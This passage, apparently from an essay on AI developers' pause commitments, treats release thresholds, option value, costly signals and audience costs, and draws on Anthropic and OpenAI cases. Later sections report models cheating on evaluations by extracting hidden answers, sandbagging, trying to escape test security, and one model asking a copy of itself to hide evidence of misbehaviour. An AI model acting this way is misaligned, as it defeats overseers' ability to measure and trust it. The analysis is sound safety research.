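### The value of waiting

Suppose the model without safeguards has a 5% starting probability of being dangerous. Releasing it now is worth 0.45, so a company that compares only "release" with "never release" will go ahead. But suppose a conclusive test will soon be available. If the company waits for the test, it will release the model in the 95% of cases where it is safe and lose nothing in the other 5%. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95, which is 0.5 more than releasing now. The difference equals the expected harm avoided (0.05 × 10). Waiting for the 80/90 test described above would add about 0.3.

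Economists developed this argument for irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Development rules out preserving the area later, so a planner who expects to learn more should require more than a positive expected net benefit before building. Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied the idea to firms in *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that can postpone an expensive investment holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it invests. The value of being able to wait is called option value.

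The option value depends on how much of the damage is permanent. If the company could withdraw a dangerous model quickly enough to lose 2 units instead of 10, waiting would add only 0.1. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published or stolen weights. OpenAI's framework restricts its main categories to harms that are immediate or that nobody could feasibly remedy, so its thresholds cover the cases where waiting should be worth most.

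A conclusive test is worth 10p when p is below the 9.1% bar and 1 − p when it is above, so its value is highest when p is at the bar. Cases near the bar also take the longest to resolve. Anthropic observed in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it needs more time to determine a model's status as models approach a threshold.

Delay has drawbacks too, and the 0.5 is an upper limit because it ignores them. In the example, waiting for the conclusive test stops being worthwhile if the delay destroys more than 53% of the model's benefit, or more than 36% for the imperfect test. Some delays may increase harm. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Defenders who have to wait for such a model remain exposed to attackers who have found another tool.

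A harder objection is that some evidence comes only from deployment. Anthropic expected that running its new safeguards would uncover unforeseen problems. It needed real traffic to learn how often its filters blocked legitimate requests, and it paid outsiders to attack the filters on the released model. It also admitted that it did not know how a model's help in a controlled trial translates to the real world. If only release can produce the missing evidence, a company that waits accepts the drawbacks of delay without getting that evidence.

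A staged release answers part of this objection. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities before widening access, and a company can learn a good deal this way while few people have the model. But testers the company chooses will not behave like criminals, so they may miss what criminals would find.

### Four decisions under doubt

In four cases since May 2025, Anthropic or OpenAI strengthened safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that the model needed them. These cases show how much each company knew when it acted.

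Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which adds stronger protection for the model's weights and filters that block help with biological weapons. The company had decided to use these safeguards before it knew whether the model needed them. The previous model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic expected the next one to come close to the threshold and wanted to practise with the safeguards first.

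Anthropic's most informative test was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much, although every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below both thresholds, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger, which was reasonable for such a small trial. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points on each score, and changing the internet group's score alone by that much would give a ratio anywhere from 1.7 to 5.3.

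The other tests gave conflicting results. On one long virology task, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set for ruling the danger in. On another it scored 0.72, in a middle zone that called for more testing. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same family, also landed in the middle zone on both virology tasks, but Anthropic judged that it was below the threshold and released it without the ASL-3 safeguards. Its ratio in the planning trial was 1.70, which supports that decision. Even so, Anthropic had to use judgment to decide what it "cannot rule out", and a standard based on what it had proved would also have required judgment.

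Anthropic said it would keep testing Claude Opus 4 and might remove the extra safeguards if they turned out to be unnecessary. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that the company was not certain of the danger but had not ruled it out, according to *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It treated the system as "High" for biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. It argued that earlier models had already been on the verge of High, and that although each new one was only slightly better, small improvements can add up to cross a threshold. A company that compared each model only with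 the one before could miss this cumulative change.

The evidence about ChatGPT agent was mixed. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave it ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model had averaged 1.5. It failed on hard virology questions, as o3 had. Experts who spent several hours with it found mistakes that could set back a moderately experienced person by months. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a thread on X that he could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

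The precaution soon became routine. OpenAI used nearly the same words about the reasoning version of GPT-5, and by February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High for biology because it had treated other recent models that way. Once a company has the safeguards, keeping them on is easier than proving that the next, more capable model does not need them.

GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. The company used three "canary" tests for early warning, covering finding weaknesses, attacking consistently, and running a whole operation on a simulated network. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes success on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the tests leave out much of what makes a real attack hard, such as defenders who notice it. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test, but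 GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule High out.

OpenAI had found GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for High, and its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, improved only slightly. On OpenAI's consistency benchmark, the score rose from 87% to 90%, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside assessment, gives another reason for doubt. GPT-5.3-Codex did well on separate tasks but was weak at long-term planning and completed none of the scenarios in the CyScenarioBench benchmark. OpenAI's public statements also differed. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman called it the company's first model that "hits 'high'", while the company's own announcement said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

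The stakes were higher with Astra because OpenAI requires safeguards at the "Critical" level even during development. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given a general goal. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of preliminary tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

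OpenAI then looked for stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. During the test, it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gave an ordinary operating system account full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. It also judged its safeguards sufficient for release and released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

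OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding, but it had begun to act by the start of that period. If it had waited for proof, Astra would have spent those weeks under weaker controls. The finding still required judgment, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems, while the examples in OpenAI's announcement involve a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued for more tests.

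None of the first three decisions prevented a release. In the worked example, adding cheap safeguards makes sense when the probability of danger is about 1%, so even a company unwilling to sacrifice much revenue might add them. The three cases show that developers will act on doubt by adding a filter or a security control, but they are much weaker evidence about whether developers would withhold a finished model. The Astra case is more informative because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

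### When the measure fails

A trigger needs a number or finding that two honest people would interpret the same way. METR (2026) could not get such a result when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted partial work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

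METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure. This gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because it removed the only data on several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

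A company that had promised to pause at a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, would have continued under the usual scoring and paused under the other two. Each scoring method is defensible. METR did not set out to measure cheating, but someone worried about cyberattacks might consider the ability to break into a scoring system relevant. If the company chose the method after seeing the results, it could decide whether to pause without technically breaking its promise. Fixing the method in advance would prevent this, but METR had a standard method and still did not consider its result robust. It instead based its view of Sol on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not Critical for AI self-improvement.

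Tests also fail in other ways. Anthropic had set a threshold of 22.1%, the average expert score, on a virology test that includes images. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had cleared for release without ASL-3 safeguards, already exceeded it, and Anthropic decided that the test was no longer informative. It may well have been right, but a company under pressure could use the same reasoning to dismiss an inconvenient result.

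A score can also be too high because the model found the answers online, or too low because it refused to respond. On one biology test, GPT-5.2's reasoning version refused or gave only a deliberately safe answer 30% of the time, which made it look less able than it was. OpenAI counts such responses as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI also warned in its ChatGPT agent report that its confidence intervals can be too narrow for tests with few problems, because they capture the variation between a model's attempts at the same problems but not all of the variation between problems.

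Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. In the worked example, one clear result lowers the probability of danger from 30% to 8.7%. A second clear result from an independent test of the same quality would lower it to 2.1%. But if both tests miss the same dangerous models, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 8.7%. Three canary tests may all miss the same dangerous models if none of the tests includes active defenders.

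### Margins and early warnings

If a company cannot measure an ability precisely, it can act before the model reaches the threshold. How early it has to act depends on how fast models improve between tests and how much more outsiders could get out of a model than the testers did. Suppose, for illustration, that the ability doubles every six months and the company tests every six months. The company has to act at half the threshold, or a model could cross it between tests. If skilled users might also get one and a half times as much out of the model as the testers, the company has to act at a third of the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy made similar allowances. It required a full assessment once a model had improved on relevant automated tests by as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would bring, or once six months of better prompting and fine-tuning had accumulated. The assessment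 had to allow for improvements a thief or a customer might later make to the model.

OpenAI makes a similar allowance by treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also promised to begin work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. But a company that sets a very wide margin will restrict many harmless models, and its leaders will come to see the trigger as a formality.

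An early-warning test reduces this burden by attaching a modest response to a low trigger. Anthropic's policy had one for the automation of AI research. When a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security nearly ready and would begin testing for the threshold itself. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol would matter much less here, because a measurement can justify preparing for a pause even if it is too rough to justify the pause itself. All three estimates are above eight hours, and although the lowest interval begins at five, few people would deny that the model was at least near the warning level.

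A warning can also be a public forecast. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below its High threshold for cyberattacks but that the company expected models to cross it soon. Less than three months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Such a forecast gives customers time to prepare for restrictions and makes it harder for the company to claim afterwards that it could not have foreseen the crossing.

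### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that can tell it is being tested might deliberately do badly (sandbagging). This would weaken the clear result, which is the result a company relies on most. Suppose half of the dangerous models that the 80/90 test would have caught recognise the test and hide their ability, so that it catches only 40% of dangerous models. A clear result then lowers a 30% starting probability of danger to 22% instead of 8.7%, and the company can safely act on a clear result only if the starting probability was below about 13%, rather than 31%.

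Under OpenAI's framework, the response to sandbagging is either to find a test that overcomes it or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. The bound is difficult to set because sandbagging would hide the evidence needed to set it.

The same problem affects tests of a model's behaviour as well as its capabilities. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was so easy to see. It credited OpenAI for monitoring the model widely inside the company and for not training the model's written reasoning to look good, since such training might have taught it to hide its intentions. But METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour,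 because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Astra's results fit that description. OpenAI gave models extremely hard tasks in tests where they could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to improved alignment training, which teaches a model to respect the limits people set for it. That may be the whole explanation, but a model that had become better at recognising such tests would have produced the same score. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish between these explanations, and that an assessor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

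## What makes observers believe the promise

A published pause commitment gives outsiders little information about whether an AI company's leaders intend to keep it, because leaders who only want credit for making one can publish the same document. Testers have a similar problem when a model behaves well in a test it recognises.

### Talk, and acts that cost something

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice and nobody can enforce it. Cheap talk can still be informative. A driver who signals a left turn wants other drivers to believe her and has no reason to lie. But a company that says it would give up a great deal of revenue for safety does have a reason to lie, because the claim may attract staff, customers and friendlier regulators even if it is false.

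A costly signal is an act that reveals intentions because someone without those intentions would find it too expensive. Suppose a trustworthy reputation is worth B to a company, and the act costs c if its leaders are committed to their promise and d if they are not. Only committed leaders will perform the act if

c < B < d

Spending a lot of money does not by itself make a promise believable. If a safety laboratory costs $50 million whether or not a company's leaders intend to keep their promise, and a trustworthy reputation is worth $100 million, both sincere and insincere companies will build the laboratory.

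Clear wording can help observers distinguish leaders who are committed to pausing from those who are not. Suppose a company loses 10 units if it visibly breaks a clear promise, and its next model has an even chance of meeting the trigger for a pause. If the trigger is met, committed leaders would fail to pause one time in ten, and uncommitted leaders seven times in ten. The expected penalty for making a clear promise is then 0.5 units for committed leaders and 3.5 for uncommitted ones. If clear wording earns trust worth 2 units, only the committed leaders will choose it.

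A vague promise is weaker evidence that a company is uncommitted than a clear promise is that it is committed, because committed leaders may also avoid precision while the science is unsettled. If 30% of committed companies and 3% of uncommitted ones write clear promises, an observer who thinks a company is 50% likely to be committed should raise that estimate to 91% after reading a clear promise, but lower it only to 42% after reading a vague one.

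*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a national leader can send a costly signal. She can sink costs by spending money at the start, for example to mobilise troops, or she can tie her hands by making a promise that her own public will punish her for breaking. This punishment is an audience cost, the loss a promiser suffers because others see the promise broken. Money already spent on mobilisation may show that she cares about the dispute, but unlike an audience cost, it gives her no extra reason to fight later. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war. An AI developer that ties its hands similarly risks getting stuck in a pause that its leaders have come to think pointless but cannot abandon without a scandal.

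A developer that commits to pause also stands to lose more than a leader whose threat succeeds. The leader never has to carry out the threat, so a determined leader may lose nothing. If the developer's model meets the trigger, the developer has to pause and accept the losses, even if everyone firmly believed the promise.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It counts public commitments to test models as tying hands, and large investments in test facilities as sunk costs. It adds two kinds of signal. Instalment costs fall due over time, as when a company accepts continuing verification of its systems. Reducible costs come at the start, but the company may recover them later, as when it invests in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

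CSET gave the example of Anthropic holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. It classed the delay as an instalment cost because Anthropic could not recover what it lost by waiting. Helen Toner, who co-wrote CSET's report, was then on the board of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. The delay is evidence of commitment only to the extent that an uncommitted company would have released sooner, and a company that merely doubted its product was ready would also have waited.

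A more recent case looks more expensive for the developer. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. It gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare for attacks by similar models. Withholding a developer's most capable model is hard to fake. But a long report on a model too capable to release publicly is also good advertising, and an observer would have to weigh that benefit against the lost sales.

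*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal works only if the community understands it as intended. A company that stops training for a month might be keeping a safety promise, repairing a technical fault or waiting for chips. If the company doesn't say which trigger the model met, even a sincere pause may earn it little trust.

### When no pause follows

An example with invented numbers shows how much an observer can learn from a pause or the lack of one. The observer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be committed or uncommitted to its promise to pause. When a model meets the trigger, a committed developer pauses 90% of the time, because even sincere leaders sometimes fail. An uncommitted developer pauses 30% of the time, because pausing sometimes suits it. Neither pauses when the trigger hasn't been met.

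If the developer pauses, the probability that it is committed rises to

0.50 × 0.90 / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.75

If everyone knows that the model met the trigger and the developer does not pause, the probability falls to

0.50 × 0.10 / (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.70) = 0.125

Credibility, here meaning the chance of a pause next time, changes less than this because an uncommitted developer sometimes pauses too. It starts at 60%, rises to 75% after a pause, and falls to 37.5% after the breach.

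Now suppose the observer gives only a 50% chance to the model having met the trigger. A committed developer would then carry on without a pause 55% of the time (the half of cases where there was nothing to pause for, plus a tenth of the rest), and an uncommitted one 85% of the time. When no pause comes, the probability of commitment falls only to

0.50 × 0.55 / (0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.85) ≈ 0.39

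The developer loses 11 points of trust instead of 37.5, even though it may have broken its promise in the same way. The table gives the result for other degrees of doubt.

| Observer's probability that the model met the trigger | Probability of commitment after no pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 75% | 30% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 100% | 12.5% |

Raising the observer's confidence from 75% to 100% adds 17 points to the penalty, more than raising it from 0% to 50%. A developer that wants to avoid blame therefore only has to maintain reasonable doubt about whether its model is over the threshold, without persuading anyone that it is below. Conflicting test results, like those for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, create plenty of doubt.

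Uncertainty has less effect on the reward for pausing. In this example, a pause proves that the model met the trigger, so it still raises the belief to 75%. The gap between pausing and carrying on shrinks from 62.5 points to about 36. A company that values its reputation therefore keeps more than half of its reason to pause, provided it announces the pause and explains why.

If no pause comes in the unclear case, the observer also lowers the probability that the model met the trigger from 50% to 29%, because a committed developer would probably have paused if it had. This helps developers that people already trust. If the observer had started out 90% sure of the developer's commitment, no pause in the unclear case would reduce that belief to 85%, while a breach of a trigger known to be met would reduce it to 56%.

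Doubt about whether its stricter rules apply protects a developer that does nothing, but the developer can deliberately give up this protection. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it removed much of that doubt and made doing nothing more damaging to itself. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access as an employee, could remove the doubt even if the company preferred to keep it.

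### An honest change that looks like cheating

Matthew Canzoneri described the central bank's version of this problem in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (1985). A central bank has its own forecast of how much money people will want to hold. If it expects them to want more, it should create more, which will not raise inflation if the forecast is right. If the forecast is too high, inflation rises even though the bank acted properly. But a bank that wanted to surprise people with inflation could create the same amount of money and blame its forecast. The public sees the inflation but not the forecast, so it cannot tell an honest mistake from a broken promise.

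The public can respond by ignoring what a central bank says about its forecasts. In the arrangement Canzoneri considers, people lose confidence in the bank for a time whenever inflation passes a fixed limit. This gives the bank a reason not to cheat, but an honest bank with a bad forecast suffers the same loss of confidence. If the arrangement works perfectly, no bank cheats, so every bank the public punishes is innocent. The public still cannot relent, because a bank that expected forgiveness would have a reason to cheat.

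A developer's internal test results are like the bank's forecast. In the unclear case above, five out of seven developers that do not pause have a model that never met the trigger, so an observer who treated every missing pause as a breach would usually be wrong. But accepting every explanation would make the promise easy to break. The same problem arises when a developer cites unpublished results to justify raising a threshold.

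A developer's explanation for not pausing helps to the extent that uncommitted developers would find it harder to give. Suppose a developer does not pause after a model has clearly met the trigger, and an observer therefore puts the probability that the developer is committed at 12.5%. The developer then says that new evidence showed the trigger to be mistaken. If any developer can say this, the observer should stay at 12.5%. But suppose independent experts check the evidence, and would confirm such a claim for eight in ten committed developers that failed to pause and only one in ten uncommitted ones. Their confirmation then brings the probability back up to 53%.

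### Reputation over many releases

So far, each kind of developer has behaved in a fixed way, but leaders who expect further releases may change what they do now to influence what people believe later. David Kreps and Robert Wilson modeled this effect in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), using a chain of shops that faces a possible new rival in one town after another. A price war loses money for an ordinary chain, but there is a small chance that the chain is tough and always fights. An ordinary chain will then fight in the early towns too, so that later rivals believe it is tough. If a rival stays away whenever it thinks a price war is at least 50% likely, then with ten towns to go, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chain is tough is enough to keep the rival out.

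David Backus and John Driffill applied the same reasoning to economic policy in *Inflation and Reputation* (1985). The public does not know whether a policymaker will never create surprise inflation or would like to. A policymaker who is tempted keeps inflation low at first to pass for one who is not, then gives in later, when there is less time left to benefit from a good reputation. Backus and Driffill thus gave a more detailed account of Barro and Gordon's argument that concern for reputation can partly replace enforcement.

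Suppose an uncommitted developer loses 3 units by pausing and gains 1 unit from public trust on each later release. It will pause only while it expects more than three further releases. While many releases lie ahead, committed and uncommitted developers behave almost alike. If uncommitted developers pause 80% of the time instead of 30%, a pause raises an observer's belief that the developer is committed from 50% to only 53%. The public is safer but learns little about what the developer will do when the stakes rise.

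Reputation stops motivating developers to keep their promises when they no longer expect to need others' trust. AI developers have no fixed last release, but their leaders might come to believe that the next model will decide who dominates the market, or will be so capable that past goodwill no longer matters. Either belief would weaken their reason to protect their reputation. Leaders would be most likely to think this about their most capable model, which is also the one for which the public most needs the promise to hold. A good record on chatbots is therefore limited evidence that a developer will keep its promise for a model that can do the work of an AI researcher.

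Repetition helps observers who can never be sure whether a model met a trigger. One unclear case without a pause lowers an observer's probability that the developer is committed from 50% to 39%. A second lowers it to 30%, and by the fifth it is 10%, lower than after a single clear breach. An observer who keeps a record can therefore catch a developer that always has an excuse. As with repeated tests of a model, this works only if the cases are independent.

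### Voters and broken promises

Tying hands works only if an audience punishes broken promises. Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys about foreign policy. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked Americans about an invented crisis in which one country invades another. Some respondents read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to use force and then did not. The United States stayed out in both versions, so the difference in approval measures the penalty for the empty threat alone. That penalty was 16 percentage points, and it grew when the president had escalated further before backing down. Of those who disapproved, 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

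Unlike a threat, which is a promise to act, a pause commitment is a promise not to act. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested both kinds of promise. The study randomly assigned 2,226 Americans, recruited online in 2014, to six versions of Tomz's crisis. In some versions, the president promised to stay out and then sent troops. This most closely matches a developer that promises to withhold a model and then releases it. Some respondents also read that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with the change. The table shows how many respondents approved.

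| What the president did | No reason given | New information |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, and stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened force, and used it | 53% | not tested |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for breaking a threat and 12 for breaking a promise to stay out. New information reduced the penalty for breaking the promise to 2 points, which could easily be chance, and turned the penalty for breaking the threat into a 14-point gain. A follow-up survey tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty, and the intelligence reduced it slightly more.

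The penalty for breaking a promise to stay out may be smaller because of how the promise was worded. The threat specified exactly what would trigger it, while Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may have understood the promise as applying only "at this time". Most frameworks can be read similarly because they do not say how long a threshold will remain unchanged.

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had earlier tested how new information affects people's reactions to empty threats in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). Levy and colleagues report that 33% approved of a president who never got involved, and 39% of one who made a threat and then backed down after citing new information. The difference was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the explanation removed the penalty for backing down. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) also found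 that a stated justification reduces this penalty.

These results are encouraging for a developer that honestly revises a bad threshold, but they also suggest that audience costs may not deter dishonest revisions. The questionnaire stated as fact that the president had new information, so respondents had no reason to suspect an excuse. Observers of a real developer have to judge whether the information exists and whether it justifies the change. If they are as forgiving as the survey respondents, an uncommitted developer needs only a plausible report to escape most of the penalty.

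Researchers also disagree about what people punish when a leader backs down. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva by the researchers who ran the study, describes a survey experiment in which perceived incompetence lowered approval by 28%, far more than inconsistency did. They think respondents who do not know why a leader backed down guess that the leader misjudged the situation. Levy and colleagues instead found that worries about whether other countries would believe future American promises mattered more than competence. If the first group is right, a developer that moves a threshold will lose trust mainly because it seems to have set the threshold badly, and publishing its reasons early would protect it better than keeping the old threshold.

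### The evidence from real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. They looked for such costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders seldom make threats clear enough to trap themselves. The public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement, and it cares about national honour whether or not the leader made a threat. Authoritarian governments that receive threats do not seem to reason about their opponents' voters as the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. On their reading, the leader who backed down in the Suez crisis of 1956 escaped punishment for doing so, even though the ultimatum was unusually clear.

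They also think surveys exaggerate the penalty, because a questionnaire draws respondents' attention to a broken threat they might never notice in the news. This objection seems even stronger for AI developers, because a change to one definition in a long policy document is much easier to miss than a president calling off a war.

Defenders of audience costs respond that leaders who fear the penalty will avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the strongest audience costs will rarely show up in history. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders do sometimes abandon threats, and that researchers can see what follows. The same selection effect applies to developers' frameworks. A developer that fears the embarrassment of breaking a clear promise may write a vague one, so a scarcity of public breaches is weak evidence of its good faith.

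The excuses that Snyder and Borghard list have close counterparts in AI. A leader can argue that the opponent did something the threat did not cover, and a developer can argue that its model's new ability is different from the one its threshold describes. A leader can claim that a minor step, such as boycotting the Olympics, carried out the threat, and a developer can add a filter and call it the required safeguard. Some reversals are also reasonable. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after it realised that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there, and a public that punished this would have encouraged worse policy.

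Snyder and Borghard study threats made during a crisis, not promises made well beforehand. Developers write most of their commitments long before a model meets a trigger, so neither the historical cases nor the surveys directly test this kind of promise. Together they suggest that an audience cost exists when people notice a breach, but that it is modest and a good explanation can remove most of it. It may make leaders hesitate to skip a pause that would cost little, but it is unlikely to decide the matter when a pause would lose a company billions of dollars.

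### Customers, staff, investors and regulators

The respondents in these surveys had nothing to gain from the broken promise, but a developer's customers often do. In *Trade Rage*, a survey experiment about tariffs, Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs, but they generally supported backing down, apparently because they did not want to pay higher prices. Customers waiting for a better model may feel the same way about a pause. They might think the company should never have made its promise, and still be glad when the company breaks it. Customers such as hospitals or banks are exceptions, because they might suffer if malicious users got hold of a model with weak safeguards.

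Investors can push a company to break its commitment to pause, because a pause delays revenue and breaking the commitment may raise the company's value. Investors who fear lawsuits or an accident would have reason to want the commitment kept, but only if they think the danger is real and the losses would reach them.

Staff can judge better than outsiders whether the company has kept its promise, since many of them can see the test results. In the worked example, after the company fails to pause, an employee who knows that the model met the trigger has 12.5% confidence in the promise, while an outsider who thinks there is a 50% chance that it did has 39%. Employees can also resign, which hurts a company that competes for a small number of specialists. But many own shares, and each time a disappointed group leaves, the remaining workforce is likely to be more tolerant of the next breach. Where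 the law allows, a regulator can impose much heavier losses than any of these audiences, and it may be able to demand the evidence.

People who want access to a withheld model can also make it easier for the developer to break its promise. *Untying Hands* (2022) found, again in experiments, that the opposing side in a dispute can reduce the public penalty for backing down by offering reassurance, making a counterthreat or presenting the retreat as the right thing to do. A government agency that wanted the model could argue that a responsible company would not leave defenders without it. The developer would then have a respectable reason to release the model, whether or not the argument was sound.

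In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training. Audiences could react to a real revision, but it is hard to separate their dislike of the change from their opinion of the new policy. A survey of business customers could separate the two by copying Tomz's design. Every customer would read about the same developer, model release and safeguards, but only half would also read that the developer had once promised to hold the model back.

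## Rules for changing the rule

If an AI company publishes the rules for changing a danger threshold along with the threshold itself, observers can more easily tell an honest change from an evasive one. Even those who cannot judge the evidence can check whether the company followed its own procedure. This check is useful only to the extent that the procedure would hinder a company acting in bad faith.

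### Conditions written in advance

A company can state in its commitment exactly what would end it. For example, it might hold its threshold for biological weapons until a trial with 200 participants finds that models at that level give no significant help. That result then triggers the change, and if the condition is well worded, nobody has much left to decide. But the company has to guess, perhaps years ahead, which facts will matter. It can also abuse this approach by choosing a condition it expects to meet soon, or one only its own staff can measure.

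After the 2008 financial crisis, interest rates were close to zero and could hardly fall further, so central banks tried to encourage spending by publicly saying that rates would stay low. Campbell, Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, distinguish two kinds of guidance. "Delphic" guidance, named after the Greek oracle, forecasts the economy and what the bank will probably do. "Odyssean" guidance, named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast, commits the bank to a policy even if it later prefers another. A forecast of three years of low rates may lead people to expect a weak economy and spend less, whereas a promise to keep rates low even after the economy recovers gives them a reason to spend more.

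On 12 December 2012, the US Federal Reserve said it expected to keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, the Fed projected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead, and long-term inflation expectations remained stable. Unemployment was then 7.7%. Charles Evans, president of the Chicago Fed and one of the economists behind the Delphic–Odyssean distinction, had proposed a similar rule with limits of 7% for unemployment and 3% for inflation.

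The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, insisted that the numbers were "thresholds, not triggers", meaning that unemployment of 6.5% would lead the Fed to consider raising rates but would not oblige it to. He told Congress in July 2013 that the Fed would be unlikely to raise rates if unemployment fell because people had given up looking for work. The guidance therefore restricted the Fed only by ruling out an early increase. It worked like the test used as a veto in the earlier release model.

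In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, the Fed dropped its unemployment threshold. It said it would look at a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial markets, and that its intentions had not changed. Narayana Kocherlakota, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted against the new wording because he thought it weakened the credibility of the inflation target. The threshold had stopped being useful just as unemployment approached it, but the Fed kept its commitment. It first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%.

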